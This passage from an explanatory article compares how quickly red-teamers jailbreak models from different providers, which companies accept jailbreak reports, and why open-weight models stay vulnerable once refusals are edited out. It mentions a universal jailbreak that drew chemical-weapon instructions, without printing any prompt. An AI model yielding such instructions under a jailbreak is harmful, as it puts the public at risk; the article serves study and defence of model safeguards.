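If robustness comes mainly from deliberate work, models from providers that do less of it will be easier to jailbreak, even when they are equally capable. Davies reports that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for others. FAR.AI found a similar gap between providers.

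Providers also differ in how they learn about new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give people a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

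The two companies with reporting routes also had the models that did best in FAR.AI's test. Reports may have helped them fix weaknesses, but a company that invests in safeguards is also more likely to set up a reporting programme, so this doesn't show that the reporting routes led to the better results.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models complicate any statement about model generations, because a new release doesn't replace the old one. Any jailbreak prompt that works on a downloaded copy of Llama 3.3 will keep working on that copy.

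The high scores of Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-120b apply to the models as their developers released them, and are weak evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker who edits out the refusals. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, experts broke open-weight models about as fast as the less well-defended hosted ones.

The institute sees more promise in leaving harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what a jailbreak would extract. Its early evidence suggests that this can remove dangerous knowledge and preserve useful skills, but it is unclear how precisely. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective for open protein models, but that further training might undo it.
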